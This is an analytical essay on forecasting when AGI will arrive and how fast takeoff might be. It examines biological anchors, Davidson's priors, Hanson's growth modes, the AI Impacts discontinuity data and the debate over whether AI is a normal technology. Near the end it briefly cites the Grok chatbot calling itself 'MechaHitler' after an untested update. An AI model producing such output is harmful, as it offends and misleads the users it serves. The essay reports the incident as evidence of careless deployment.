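Suppose that accounting for the surroundings, or for luck, adds six orders of magnitude to the estimate. Kokotajlo thought this would hardly matter to people like himself who used the figure as a loose upper limit, and it would indeed make little difference to Cotra's overall forecast. Her evolution anchor becomes affordable only around 2100, so by then it contributes about half of its 10% weight. Removing it would lower her probability for 2100 from 78% to about 73%.

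Underestimating evolution's computation matters a great deal to anyone who uses the upper bound to set a date. Karnofsky's case for 2100 rested partly on developers being able to repeat that computation by then. If the true total is a million times larger, they won't be able to. Once chip prices and algorithms have levelled off, as Cotra assumed, affordable computation grows only as fast as the economy, which at 3% a year takes about 470 years to grow a millionfold. Kokotajlo agreed that the date could slip by decades or even centuries for people who use the figure this way, and thought they should stop doing so.

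Karnofsky's case for 2100 loses the part that seemed to require the least confidence in researchers. It still has support, because he also relied on the anchors that require less compute and on eighty years of research.

### Could engineers do as well?

The third premise can mean two things. It might mean that engineers could copy evolution, animals and all. They would hardly need to understand intelligence, but they would need enough computation to simulate the environment and make up for any bad luck. Or it might mean that engineers using their own methods would waste no more computation than natural selection did. On this second reading, the premise is a judgement about how good engineers are, and most of Sempere's objection no longer applies, because a model that learns from text needs almost no simulated environment. Ahuja and Schmidt noticed that critics of the anchor seldom distinguish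 the two readings. Its defenders can confuse them too, by basing their confidence on the first and their figure of 10⁴¹ on the second.

Cotra suggests that engineers could use smaller populations and clearer tests, which are good reasons to think they could beat natural selection. But Jennifer Lin worries, according to Ahuja and Schmidt, that researchers don't yet know how to specify the huge range of brain designs that evolution searched. Those designs included elaborate feedback between regions and wiring that changes during an animal's life. If researchers search only designs that won't work, extra computation won't help.

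Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, went much further, arguing that the biological totals are almost irrelevant to when AGI will arrive. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky expected them to use computation just as differently, and thought people took comparisons of computation seriously only because they knew less about that difference.

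On his account, the date depends on how much computation is available, how much researchers know, and how much computation a mind requires given that knowledge. Of these, only available computation has a charted trend that can be extrapolated.

Yudkowsky also had a more specific complaint about medians. Around 2006, someone on the internet had put evolution's computation at roughly 10⁴³ operations and concluded that AGI was a long way off. Yudkowsky recalled dismissing the number as absurdly large. Copying evolution was attractive because it didn't require knowing how to design a mind, so the computation needed was bound to fall as people learned something about how to do that. He could have predicted this fall without knowing that it would come from gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that trains today's neural networks. By his reckoning, gradient descent had already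 lowered the estimate by ten orders of magnitude, and he expected later discoveries to lower it further. A median is supposed to be as likely to be too low as too high, so if you already know which way your estimate will move, it isn't yet your median.

Yudkowsky wrote the essay as a dialogue, in which his imaginary opponents from Open Philanthropy reasonably ask whether their calculation is at least a "soft upper bound". He answers that the method might not work at all. He suspected that a GPT-style network enlarged to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Later models have since passed that point. His opponents reply that this answer contradicts his claim that their figure is a predictable overestimate. The figure can be an overestimate only if the method would work with that much compute, and in that case it is an upper bound. Yudkowsky admits "there's some justice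 to that" and splits his claim in two. He thinks the biological estimate provides very little information about dates and, for separate reasons, that Open Philanthropy's dates are too late.

Karnofsky, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), objected that Cotra had never assumed anyone would build AI by the brute-force route she used for her estimate. She argued that once developers can afford that route, somebody may succeed by it or by any cheaper one, including one unrelated to present methods. He agreed that 10⁴³ would make a poor median but did not see how it was irrelevant, because he thought people could use computation at least as intelligently as evolution had.

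He said he would reconsider the 20 watts, and be interested in a forecast based on power, if AI had improved steadily as it used more power, if it had reached insect-like abilities while using about as much power as an insect, and if no better measure were available. He thought computation did have that sort of record.

One of Karnofsky's readers argued, like Yudkowsky, that evolution and human research take different paths through the space of possible minds, so we can't infer the length of one path from the other unless somebody can show a connection. Karnofsky replied that even when two processes are very different, one can need no more computation than the other. If a friend walks to the next town in five hours, the drive should take less time than that, which is all an upper bound requires. But this assumes that the car runs, just as the evolution bound assumes that human researchers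 have a workable method, and Yudkowsky's doubt still has some force on that point.

Chess offers a test of how far computation can substitute for knowledge. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, Paul Christiano described experiments comparing a modern chess program with Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995. Modern algorithms would have let someone win that championship for about a fiftieth of what the winner spent on computation, and modern hardware for less than a thousandth. This favours Karnofsky and Cotra, since hardware helped more than ideas. But ideas mattered more for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old programs could hardly get there on any amount of hardware.

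If a method stops improving before it reaches human-level intelligence, the compute needed to scale it up doesn't set an upper bound. Natural selection evidently did reach that level. Nobody in 2020 had the same assurance about neural networks the size of a brain, yet Cotra placed 65% of her probability on the three anchors that assume such a network. The network's size in those anchors is based on biology, which doesn't show that their training method would work.

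So Yudkowsky's objection weakens the median more than the bound. Karnofsky conceded that Cotra's method, by itself, should give dates that are too late, because it leaves out routes that need less compute. Cotra thought that other omissions made the dates too early, so she treated the results as "a rough central estimate". Her median of 2050 therefore depends on a judgement that the errors roughly cancel, which can't be supported by counting neurons. Karnofsky also accepted that the anchors give no reason to change your mind if you already expect AI sooner on other grounds.

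### Why a brain does not set a floor

Yudkowsky's point that the compute required keeps falling as knowledge grows is most damaging to the lower end of the bracket, because there may be designs that need less compute than the brain. He gave several reasons to expect them. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so recognising something at a glance can take no more than about 100 sequential steps. The brain compensates by running vast numbers of neurons in parallel. A fast chip can imitate a thousand slow parallel units by doing their work in turn, but the slow units generally can't imitate the fast chip, because each step in a long calculation may have to wait for the one before. Neurons are also noisy, so exact arithmetic takes more neurons than transistors.

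Yudkowsky added that the brain uses about half a million times the minimum energy that physics allows for its computation. This is weaker evidence, because a brain that wastes energy doesn't necessarily waste operations, but it suggests that evolution left plenty of room for improvement. He was confident that people who really understood minds could build one that used fewer operations per second than the brain. To illustrate how far progress could go, he imagined a textbook from the future that explained how to build AI on a home computer from 1995.

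Karnofsky would not bet on AI software becoming a hundred times as efficient as the brain in the coming decades. He and Yudkowsky could both be right, since Karnofsky was talking about what people will achieve soon and Yudkowsky about what is possible. Karnofsky's doubt may be enough for a forecast about 2036, but a true floor would require Yudkowsky to be wrong about what is possible.

Cotra's own argument against AI that takes very little computation to train was also about likelihood. For training to take as little computation as her lifetime anchor implied, she thought, a model would probably have to run on a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the brain's computation and learn from examples lasting only one to ten seconds. Otherwise a large model would have to learn from far less data than existing ones needed. She doubted that engineers would beat nature by so much, partly because Christiano's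 brief survey of inventions found that they tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts. That pattern comes from a small set of machines, and the next machine could be an exception.

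## How do the histories of other technologies bound the yearly chance of success?

The biological anchors depend on an estimate of how much computation a mind requires. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson (2021) tried to forecast AGI without relying mainly on such an estimate. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, usually regarded as the start of AI research. Once a year this person learns how many researchers the field has, how much computation it uses and whether AGI has arrived, but nothing else about what AI systems can do. Davidson asked what this person should have believed by 2021.

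Davidson counted programs as AGI only if they also cost no more than a person doing the same work. He chose the end of 2036 as his date because Karnofsky had said in 2016 that transformative AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The simplest answer uses a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the past N days. Laplace assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that before any observations every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance that it rises tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the fraction of successes in the record after adding one imaginary sunrise and one imaginary failure.

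For AGI, the record in 2020 was 64 years of failure. The two imaginary years make it one success in 66, so the chance of failing again the next year is 65/66. If that year fails too, the chance of failure in the year after is 66/67, and so on for 16 years:

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

That leaves 16/81, or about 20%, for AGI by the end of 2036.

Davidson thought this was too high because the rule implies that the researchers at Dartmouth in 1956 should have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten, and ambitious research almost never succeeds that quickly. The 50% comes from the rule's starting record of one imaginary success in two imaginary trials, since there were no real failures to count yet. The rule's answer also depends on how you divide up the time. If each trial lasts two years instead of one, the ten-year chance is 83%, and if each lasts a month, it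 is 99%.

The years of failure correct only part of this early optimism. Under Laplace's rule, they are the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year, but a sensible person would have had doubts before the work began. Davidson compares this to seeing a building that has stood for a month and guessing that it will stand for another month, even though we knew before it was built that most buildings last much longer.

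### Choosing a lower starting chance

Davidson kept the imaginary observations but let the forecaster choose how many to include. The first-trial probability, f, is the chance of success in the first year of effort, before any result is known. The number of imaginary successes, v, which he calls "virtual successes", determines how quickly failures reduce that chance. After n failures, the next trial succeeds with probability:

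v / (v/f + n)

Here v/f is the total number of imaginary observations. Laplace's rule is the version with v = 1 and f = 1/2.

Davidson's central choice was v = 1 and f = 1/300, which amounts to one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures. Adding the 64 real failures gives a chance of 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364, for the next year. The chance of failing for 16 years in a row is:

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

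The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 16/379, or 4.2%.

With one virtual success and an f of 1/300, the total chance of success reaches 50% after 299 trials. Someone who held this view in 1956 would have given AGI an even chance of arriving by about 2255.

Sixty-four years without AGI lowered this forecast by less than one percentage point. In 1956 the same rule would have given a 16/315 chance, or 5.1%, of AGI in the first 16 years. Davidson explains why the drop is so small with the example of a traveller who has had ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. If the traveller initially put the chance of rain on any day at 1/2, the estimate for tomorrow falls to 1/12. If the initial estimate was 1/50, it falls only to 1/60, because a traveller who thinks rain is rare already expects most days to be dry.

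People who think AGI has only a 1% chance of arriving by 2036 therefore can't justify that figure by how long researchers have been trying. The figure requires a first-trial probability of about 1/1000 or less, which means that before research began, they would have expected AGI to take many centuries.

Choosing v requires judgement. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a century of effort then fails. The yearly chance drops to 1/1100 with v = 0.1, to 1/200 with v = 1, and only to 1/110 with v = 10. Davidson found the drop too large with v = 0.1 and too small with v = 10, and preferred values between 0.5 and 1. Using 0.5 would lower his 4.2% to 3.6%.

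People have always tried to save themselves work, so we could count from ancient times, and then the starting date matters more than v. With 7,000 years of failure, the chance by 2036 is only about 0.2%. But technology advanced very slowly for most of that time, so Davidson weighted each year by how much progress it contained, using the growth of French income per person as a guide. The years from 5000 BC to 1956 then counted as only 139 modern years, and the chance by 2036 with f = 1/300 was 3.1%.

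### Where 1/300 comes from

Davidson used four reference classes to bound the first-trial probability, though he thought all four arguments were fairly weak. The class he considered most relevant was ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to develop. His 11 examples of success took a median of 75 years. Experts generally thought AGI was possible in principle, and well-funded organisations were trying to build it, so he gave the field more than a 3% chance of success in its first century. This requires a first-trial probability above 1/3000. His conservative estimate was a 25% chance in 100 years, which gives 1/300, and his optimistic estimate was a 50% chance in 50 years, which gives 1/50.

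These percentages are judgements, because a list of successes can show how long success takes but not how often projects succeed. Davidson tried to allow for this in his conservative estimate, but he had no count of failed projects from which to work out how large the allowance should be.

Davidson also checked whether his method would predict an absurd number of breakthroughs when applied to everything scientists are trying to build. He assumed that they were working on ten transformative technologies in 2020 and that, on average, fewer than half of one would arrive in the next decade, which gave an upper limit of 1/100. This roughly matches the arithmetic if all ten fields have a history like AI's. A field whose yearly chance started at 1/100 and that then failed for 64 years has a 5.8% chance of success in the next ten, so ten such fields would produce an average of 0.58 technologies.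 If he expected only a quarter of a technology per decade, the limit fell to 1/300. He thought the test was important in principle but had very little confidence in the exact numbers.

His third class was developments that transformed work and society. AGI would be one of these, so its chance of arriving in any given year can't exceed the chance that some such development arrives. Davidson assumed that there have been two so far and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. This put the first-trial probability below 1/130. He found the class somewhat informative, and it can be used to quantify the common suspicion that AGI would change too much to be likely soon. But it has only two cases, and he acknowledged that perhaps no past development has had as much impact as AGI would.

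Davidson had proper data for mathematical conjectures, from AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020). AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when each was proposed and resolved, and updated the list in 2020. The list included unsolved conjectures as well as solved ones, so AI Impacts could estimate how often conjectures get resolved. About half were resolved within 100 years, and the yearly chance of resolution stayed roughly constant however long a conjecture had been open. Davidson put that chance at about 1/170.

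AI Impacts warned that biases probably distort the data. For example, a problem may get into Wikipedia because it went unsolved for a long time, or because someone solved it. The figure also comes from mathematics done almost entirely by people. Fortune (2026) reports that AI has settled a growing list of open problems since mid-2025, including an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, so the old rate is now a poor guide even to how fast conjectures are settled.

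Davidson considered this class the least informative of the four because he doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. Yet it gave him his best data, and he had only a list of successes for the class he trusted most.

He combined the limits by judgement and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. The top of this range is slightly above the limit of 1/130, which he accepted because he treated all the limits as suggestive. The range implies a chance of AGI by 2036 between 1.5% and about 9%. He thought other people could reasonably choose limits at least three times higher or lower than his.

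### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year seems a poor unit of effort for a field that grew from a handful of researchers to tens of thousands. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. He used percentages because he didn't even know the order of magnitude of the effort required, and because each additional year of research usually adds less than the one before.

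To convert his yearly figure, he assumed that it described a field growing at an ordinary pace. He took that pace to be 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers between 1930 and 2014. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year over the previous two decades. At that rate, AI gets through about two and a half ordinary years of growth in each calendar year, so the 64 years of failure count as about 159 and the next 16 years as about 40. When v is 1, the chance of success within the next m trials is m/(1/f + n + m − 1), which here gives:

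40 / (300 + 159 + 39) ≈ 8%

The number of trials has grown two and a half times, but the result only doubles because there are also more past failures to count. Other measures of the field's growth ranged from 3% to 21% a year and would give results between about 3% and 11%.

Davidson also tried counting 1% increases in the largest amount of computation used to develop a single AI system. He weighted these using the same image-recognition study as Cotra. In that study, the computation needed fell 44-fold over seven years, which is between five and six halvings. At 11% growth, total research effort would have doubled about once in that time, so he treated one doubling of research as equal to about five doublings of computation. Multiplying computation by ten then counts as about 11 ordinary years of research.

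He expected the price of computation to fall 100-fold between 2020 and 2036. GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million to train, and he considered two cases for the largest training run by 2036, one costing $100 million and the other $100 billion. Together, cheaper chips and higher spending would increase computation by 3.3 orders of magnitude in the first case and 6.3 in the second, giving a 7% or 13% chance of AGI.

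He also used the biological estimates, in one case by bracketing the requirement directly between two of them. He assumed that the first AGI would need at least as much computation as a human brain performs in two weeks, about 10²¹ FLOP, because its developers would have to run it for that long to find its faults. He took the upper end, 10⁴¹ FLOP, from Cotra's estimate for evolution. He reserved a 20% chance for requirements above that and spread the other 80% evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude in between, or 4% each. GPT-3 had already covered 2.7 of them without producing AGI, so the chance for each of the rest rose to about 4.5%. The chance of AGI by 2036 would then be 15% if computation grew by another 3.3 orders of magnitude by that year, or 28% if it grew by 6.3.

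Davidson dropped the virtual successes for this calculation because his rule works badly with an upper bound. The rule always leaves a substantial chance that success will take an extremely long time, and the only way to reduce that chance is to make early success very likely. Suppose a forecaster is sure that AGI needs more than 10²⁰ FLOP and 90% sure that it needs no more than 10⁴⁰. If each order of magnitude is a trial, the rule with one virtual success puts more than half the probability below 10²³.

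He averaged these approaches to get 15% for computation. This is higher than his other results partly because very few failures have happened yet if you start counting at 10²¹ FLOP. The average isn't an independent check on Cotra's forecast, since it relies in part on her figure for evolution.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
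| A 1% increase in total research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used | 2% | 15% | 25% |

The percentages are Davidson's estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036.

### The combined forecast

For his final estimate, Davidson gave each way of counting trials a weight of 30% and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduced the weight of any version under which AGI was likely before 2020. This gave a probability of AGI of about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

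His low estimate was 1% by 2036, and his high estimate was 18%. For the low estimate, he used a first-trial probability of 1/1000, ignored computation and gave a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. For the high estimate, he used a first-trial probability of 1/100, put most of the weight on versions that start counting in 2000 or later, and assumed a $100 billion training run by 2036. He chose 2000 because that was roughly when $1 billion could first buy machines as fast as a human brain.

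A very high first-trial probability creates another problem if you allow that AGI may be impossible. If you give impossibility a weight of 20% and otherwise expect a 1/10 chance of success in the first year, 64 years of failure raise the weight on impossibility to 67%. Your chance of AGI by 2036 is then 5.9%, lower than the 7.9% you would get by starting from 1/50.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to Davidson's report, gives his central forecast for AGI as about 11% by 2050, with an even chance only after 2100. Cotra's model gave 47% by 2050, though for transformative AI rather than AGI. The two methods also treat the distant future very differently. Cotra's anchors are amounts of computation that would probably be enough, and developers get closer to them every year. Davidson's rule has no such target, and with f = 1/300 and one virtual success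 it leaves a 20% chance that even 1,200 years of effort would fail.

### Does a first trial mean anything?

It is hard to say what "the first trial" refers to. Nobody in 1956 made an attempt that could have produced AGI, and the chance of success surely changed as computers and methods improved. For example, an inventor in 1500 had no chance of building a powered aeroplane because no engine was light enough. By 1900 suitable engines existed, and the Wright brothers flew three years later. A constant yearly chance from 1500 onwards would be badly wrong for both periods.

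Part of Davidson's answer is that a forecaster can work out the first-trial probability from a judgment about a longer period, such as a 25% chance that AGI arrives within a century of effort. Dividing the century into months instead of years produces more trials, each with a smaller chance, and hardly changes the forecast. This fixes the fault in Laplace's rule, which gives the first trial a 50% chance however short it is.

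To account for a chance of success that changes over time, he suggested starting the count later or modeling AGI as several tasks. If researchers must complete every task, the yearly chance of success is very low at first, rises for some decades, then slowly declines. Keeping the chance of AGI within a century at 25%, he got a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036 with a single task, 5.4% with two independent tasks, and 6.9% with a hundred. He got broadly similar results when researchers had to complete the tasks in order.

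He also argued that the trials are a way of spreading belief over how much effort AGI might take, and that we needn't take them literally. He expected any other reasonable way of doing this to change the answer by less than a factor of two, though he admitted that his argument for this wasn't conclusive.

These replies work for the isolated person, who has no idea how many parts are finished. The models with many parts match the simple one because, as far as that person knows, there may be only one part left. Someone who knows that several parts are unfinished can get a very different answer. Even under Laplace's generous rule, which gives a single unfinished task a 20% chance of being done by 2036, three independent unfinished tasks have only a 0.8% chance of all being done by then.

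### Ignoring how close AI has come

Davidson deliberately left out evidence about what AI systems can do, how they work and how fast they are improving, though he recognised that for some people this is the most important evidence. His framework was meant to give a starting point, such as 5%, which a forecaster would then raise or lower after looking at AI itself.

In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term probabilities too high, because existing systems were clearly not about to match people at nearly everything. He suggested that readers who felt sure AGI would not arrive by 2025 count the years until then as failures in advance. This lowered his central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

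The person in isolation would have made much the same reduction at the end of 2025, after five more years without AGI. But in mid-2025, as Fortune notes, AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The annual updates would have covered any growth in research and computation, but not what the models had achieved with it, so the person's forecast would have been the same if that growth had produced no new abilities.

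A forecaster who knows what AI can do therefore need not stay between 1% and 18%. Good evidence that several hard problems remain could justify a figure below 1%, and good evidence that AI is close to matching people at every kind of task could justify one far above 18%.

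## How do past economic and evolutionary changes bound the speed of takeoff?

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson turned from when AGI will arrive to how suddenly it will arrive. He asked how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes, and could do so within a year if they prioritised it. There must also be enough computers to run AI in place of everyone who does those tasks.

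World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for labour, so AI at the 20% mark could add something like $10 trillion a year. Davidson admitted that 20% was a fairly arbitrary starting point. He thought a few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, might reach 5%, and that by 50% AI might already be transforming the world.

Others measure takeoff between different points. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured from human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, which Davidson expected to take less than a year. Takeoff can also be measured by economic growth, for instance as the time it takes for growth to rise from 5% a year, which doubles output in 14 years, to 30%, which doubles it in under three. Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within one year. Measures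 of ability and measures of output can give different results, because AI may be able to do work that nobody has given it.

A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would still be extremely fast by ordinary standards. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the one next to it but the slope is too steep to ski down safely.

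### Foraging, farming and industry

The economy has sped up dramatically before. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described two million years of world output as three long periods, or growth modes, each with its own steady rate of growth. He added an earlier mode for comparison, the growth of the largest animal brains over the past 550 million years. These are the doubling times from his revision of May 2000, with the speed-up from each mode to the next:

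| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

If the next mode speeds up growth by a factor of 152, 246 or 144, as past modes did, the doubling time will fall from 6.3 years to 15, 9 or 16 days, respectively.

The answer looks precise, but it starts from a doubling time that nobody has observed. World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. He got 6.3 years from a formula that lets an old mode and a new one overlap:

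output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)¹ᐟᵃ

Here x and y are the outputs of the two modes taken separately, and a controls how sharply one replaces the other. When a is 1, the two outputs add up. A larger a makes the change more abrupt, and an a near zero spreads it over a very long time. Hanson's best fit for a was 2.4 for the change to farming, which competed with foraging for the same land and labour. For the change to industry it was 0.094, which makes the change so gradual that the industrial mode would not overtake the older one until 2020.

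When one mode overtakes another, the formula makes the growth rate the average of the two modes' rates, so output should have been doubling about every 12.5 years around 2020. Growth has slowed instead. The post *Hyperbolic growth* lists a doubling that took 15 years and ended in 1975, a second that took 20 years, and a third that was taking longer still. If industry's true doubling time is about 20 years, industry grew only 45 times faster than farming, and the next mode would double output in one to five months.

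Hanson also fitted a simpler model, which adds together four modes with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. It fits the past almost as well as the three-mode model, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%. But the speed-ups between its modes vary far more, and they imply a next doubling time of anywhere from under three weeks to four years. The top of that range is roughly 90 to 160 times as long as the three-mode model's 9 to 16 days.

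People have also moved from one economic mode to another only twice. The size of the first speed-up depends on the growth rate during foraging, which rests largely on two population estimates. Hanson drew on genetic studies for a population of about 10,000 two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. Those two numbers alone imply a doubling every 221,000 years, almost exactly the rate in his model. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, someone who had built an elaborate model of long-run growth conceded that "the data are so bad" that the mathematics might add little to informal debate.

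Still, the method would have done reasonably well once before. Someone in 1700 who knew farming's doubling time (909 years) and the two earlier speed-ups (152-fold and 246-fold) could have divided the first by each of the others to forecast a next doubling time of six years or just under four. If the actual doubling time is about 20 years, that forecast was three to five times too fast, while expecting farming's pace to continue would have been 45 times too slow.

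Hanson checked his models by refitting them using only data up to 1900. The four-mode version predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The three-mode version predicted only 22-fold, because it had industry overtaking the earlier mode only in about 2060. He concluded that dates are less reliable than growth rates. But industry was well under way by 1900, so this tested how well the models follow a mode that has begun, which is easier than foreseeing a new one. His dates for the next mode were also scattered. Depending on what he assumed stays the same between modes, it was due in 1976, in 1996, or at some point between 2067 and 2120.

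Some people see one continuous acceleration where Hanson sees separate modes. *Hyperbolic growth* describes successive doublings that took 1,000, 600, 200, 100 and 40 years. A smooth curve through numbers like these reaches infinity on a definite date. Hanson's best fit of this kind reached infinity in 2004, with an average error of 10%. He also cites a 1960 paper in *Science* by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, which gave the date for world population as Friday, 13 November 2026. If growth were one continuous acceleration, it should have kept speeding up after 1975, but it didn't. Hanson's separate modes allow for long periods of steady growth, which tell you little about when the next change will come.

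As an illustration, Hanson described a new growth mode that doubles the economy every 2.3 weeks and starts as gradually as industry did. In his example, it first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises that year's growth rate by about a twentieth. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. So even a gradual transition takes only about six years.

Hanson knew this would sound fantastic, and replied that accurate forecasts of farming and industry would have sounded equally fantastic beforehand. That is a good reason not to dismiss the idea, but it doesn't make it more likely. In another version of the abstract, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time of days, and I would not put it more strongly.

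### Three times the brain

The most quoted argument for a sudden takeoff comes from evolution. The human and chimpanzee lineages split only a few million years ago, and a human brain has about three times as many synapses as a chimpanzee's. Yet only humans build cities and do science. If tripling the number of synapses can make that much difference, a modest increase in the size of an AI model might too.

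The website If Anyone Builds It, in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, compares thresholds in intelligence to the one in a nuclear reaction. If each neutron leads to slightly less than one new neutron on average, the reaction dies out. Adding a little more uranium can raise that number to slightly more than one, and the reaction then grows exponentially, although the underlying physics is the same. The website takes the difference between people and chimpanzees as evidence that intelligence has at least one such threshold.

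In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about his report, Davidson (2023) quantified the comparison. Developers usually increase a model's training data in proportion to its size, so a model three times as large takes about nine times as much computation to train, or roughly one order of magnitude more. Davidson expected effective compute to grow at least fivefold a year once AI could do 20% of tasks. At fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months.

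*Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes Christiano's reply that evolution was hardly selecting for scientific ability. A chimpanzee gains little from designing tools or passing on knowledge, so there may be simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at both but that natural selection did not favour. When circumstances changed and these skills became useful, our ancestors improved quickly. AI developers, by contrast, have always wanted useful systems, so they should already have made the easy improvements. Christiano therefore expects the usefulness of AI to rise fairly smoothly.

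*Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives only even odds that such simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals exist. Culture may instead be of little use to a species until the species is already good at copying. If each attempt to copy a skill succeeds 90% of the time, the first failure comes on the tenth attempt on average, and if 95% succeed, it comes on the twentieth. A small improvement in copying can therefore double how long a discovery lasts. AI could have similar thresholds, no matter how steadily developers pursue usefulness.

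The essay gives an even lower chance, 30%, that researchers will keep finding every simple, powerful improvement. The field neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. Developers also leave most of a model's design to an automatic training process. They choose what that process optimises for, and may have to settle for something easy to measure, much as evolution selected for reproductive success. Even so, the essay ends up only slightly more favourable to a very fast takeoff.

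Whether the comparison applies to AI depends partly on why people became so much more capable than other animals. Brain size can't be the whole explanation, since an African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person. Much of our advantage is knowledge that earlier generations accumulated. Developers already train language models on the written record of that knowledge, so AI has had some of this gain and can't get it again.

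Christiano's point also depends on what we compare evolution to. It is a good one if we compare evolution to the whole research field, whose aims have been fairly constant, but weaker if we compare it to a single training run, where he grants that abrupt shifts often happen. The chimpanzee comparison is therefore a better reason to expect surprises from an individual model than a sudden jump across the whole industry. Christiano's account also has a gap, since it depends on a change in selection that nobody has dated.

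### Sudden jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year, and a new machine raises it to 800. At the earlier rate, that gain of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. The investigation called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly broke with it.

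Of the 38 trends, 20 contained a jump of at least ten years and 15 contained a large one. Twelve, or 32%, contained a jump that was both large and robust. Ten events produced these large, robust jumps, including the first transatlantic telegraph, the George Washington Bridge and nuclear weapons.

The researchers picked trends that they suspected contained jumps, so AI Impacts offers the results only as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar technologies. The 32% is the share of trends with a large, robust jump at any time in the period studied. The average rate for each trend was about one jump per thousand years, or about a 1% chance per decade, although long ancient stretches with few records pull that average down. Two of the trends were in AI, and neither the ratings of chess programs nor the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition showed a jump of more than ten years.

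*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) looked at what caused the ten big events. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until a plane could fly 1,600 miles without stopping. When one did in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. Similarly, a missile that coasts across the Atlantic has to travel at around 7,000 knots, so the first one to manage it was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace thinks that someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted this.

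AI might produce jumps in the same way. The tasks in a job depend on one another, so it may be hard to hand over a fifth of them to AI without reorganising the rest. Steady improvement in AI might then have little effect on employment in an occupation until AI can do nearly the whole job.

The number of jumps also depends on what you measure and what trend you expected. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if you assume ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years early if you assume their growth was accelerating. The 1858 telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. It was much faster than a ship for short messages, but slower for messages over about 1,400 words.

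### The slow spread of electricity

Even if AI's abilities jump, the economy may take a long time to use them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which they regard as both transformative and normal. Their central analogy is the electric motor. Electric motors existed by the 1880s, but factories did not become much more productive until the 1920s, because owners first had to redesign them around the new source of power. Computers also took decades to have a noticeable effect on economic growth.

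In his slides about the essay, Narayanan writes that AI's transformative effects will come "over decades." He and Kapoor expect adoption to stay especially slow where mistakes have serious consequences, partly because of regulation.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project reply in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI will begin to improve itself in a loop within two to ten years. They expect the resulting systems to be so capable that present estimates of what AI can't do will no longer matter. If they are right, the motor is a poor comparison, because motors didn't design their successors or help rearrange the factory.

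The AI Futures Project also doubts that organisations are as careful as Narayanan and Kapoor suppose. It cites the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update in 2025. Its owners briefly took it down, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions once it was back. This is good evidence that some companies release AI carelessly and that users forgive them, but weaker evidence about how carefully hospitals or power stations would adopt it, which is mainly what Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction covers.

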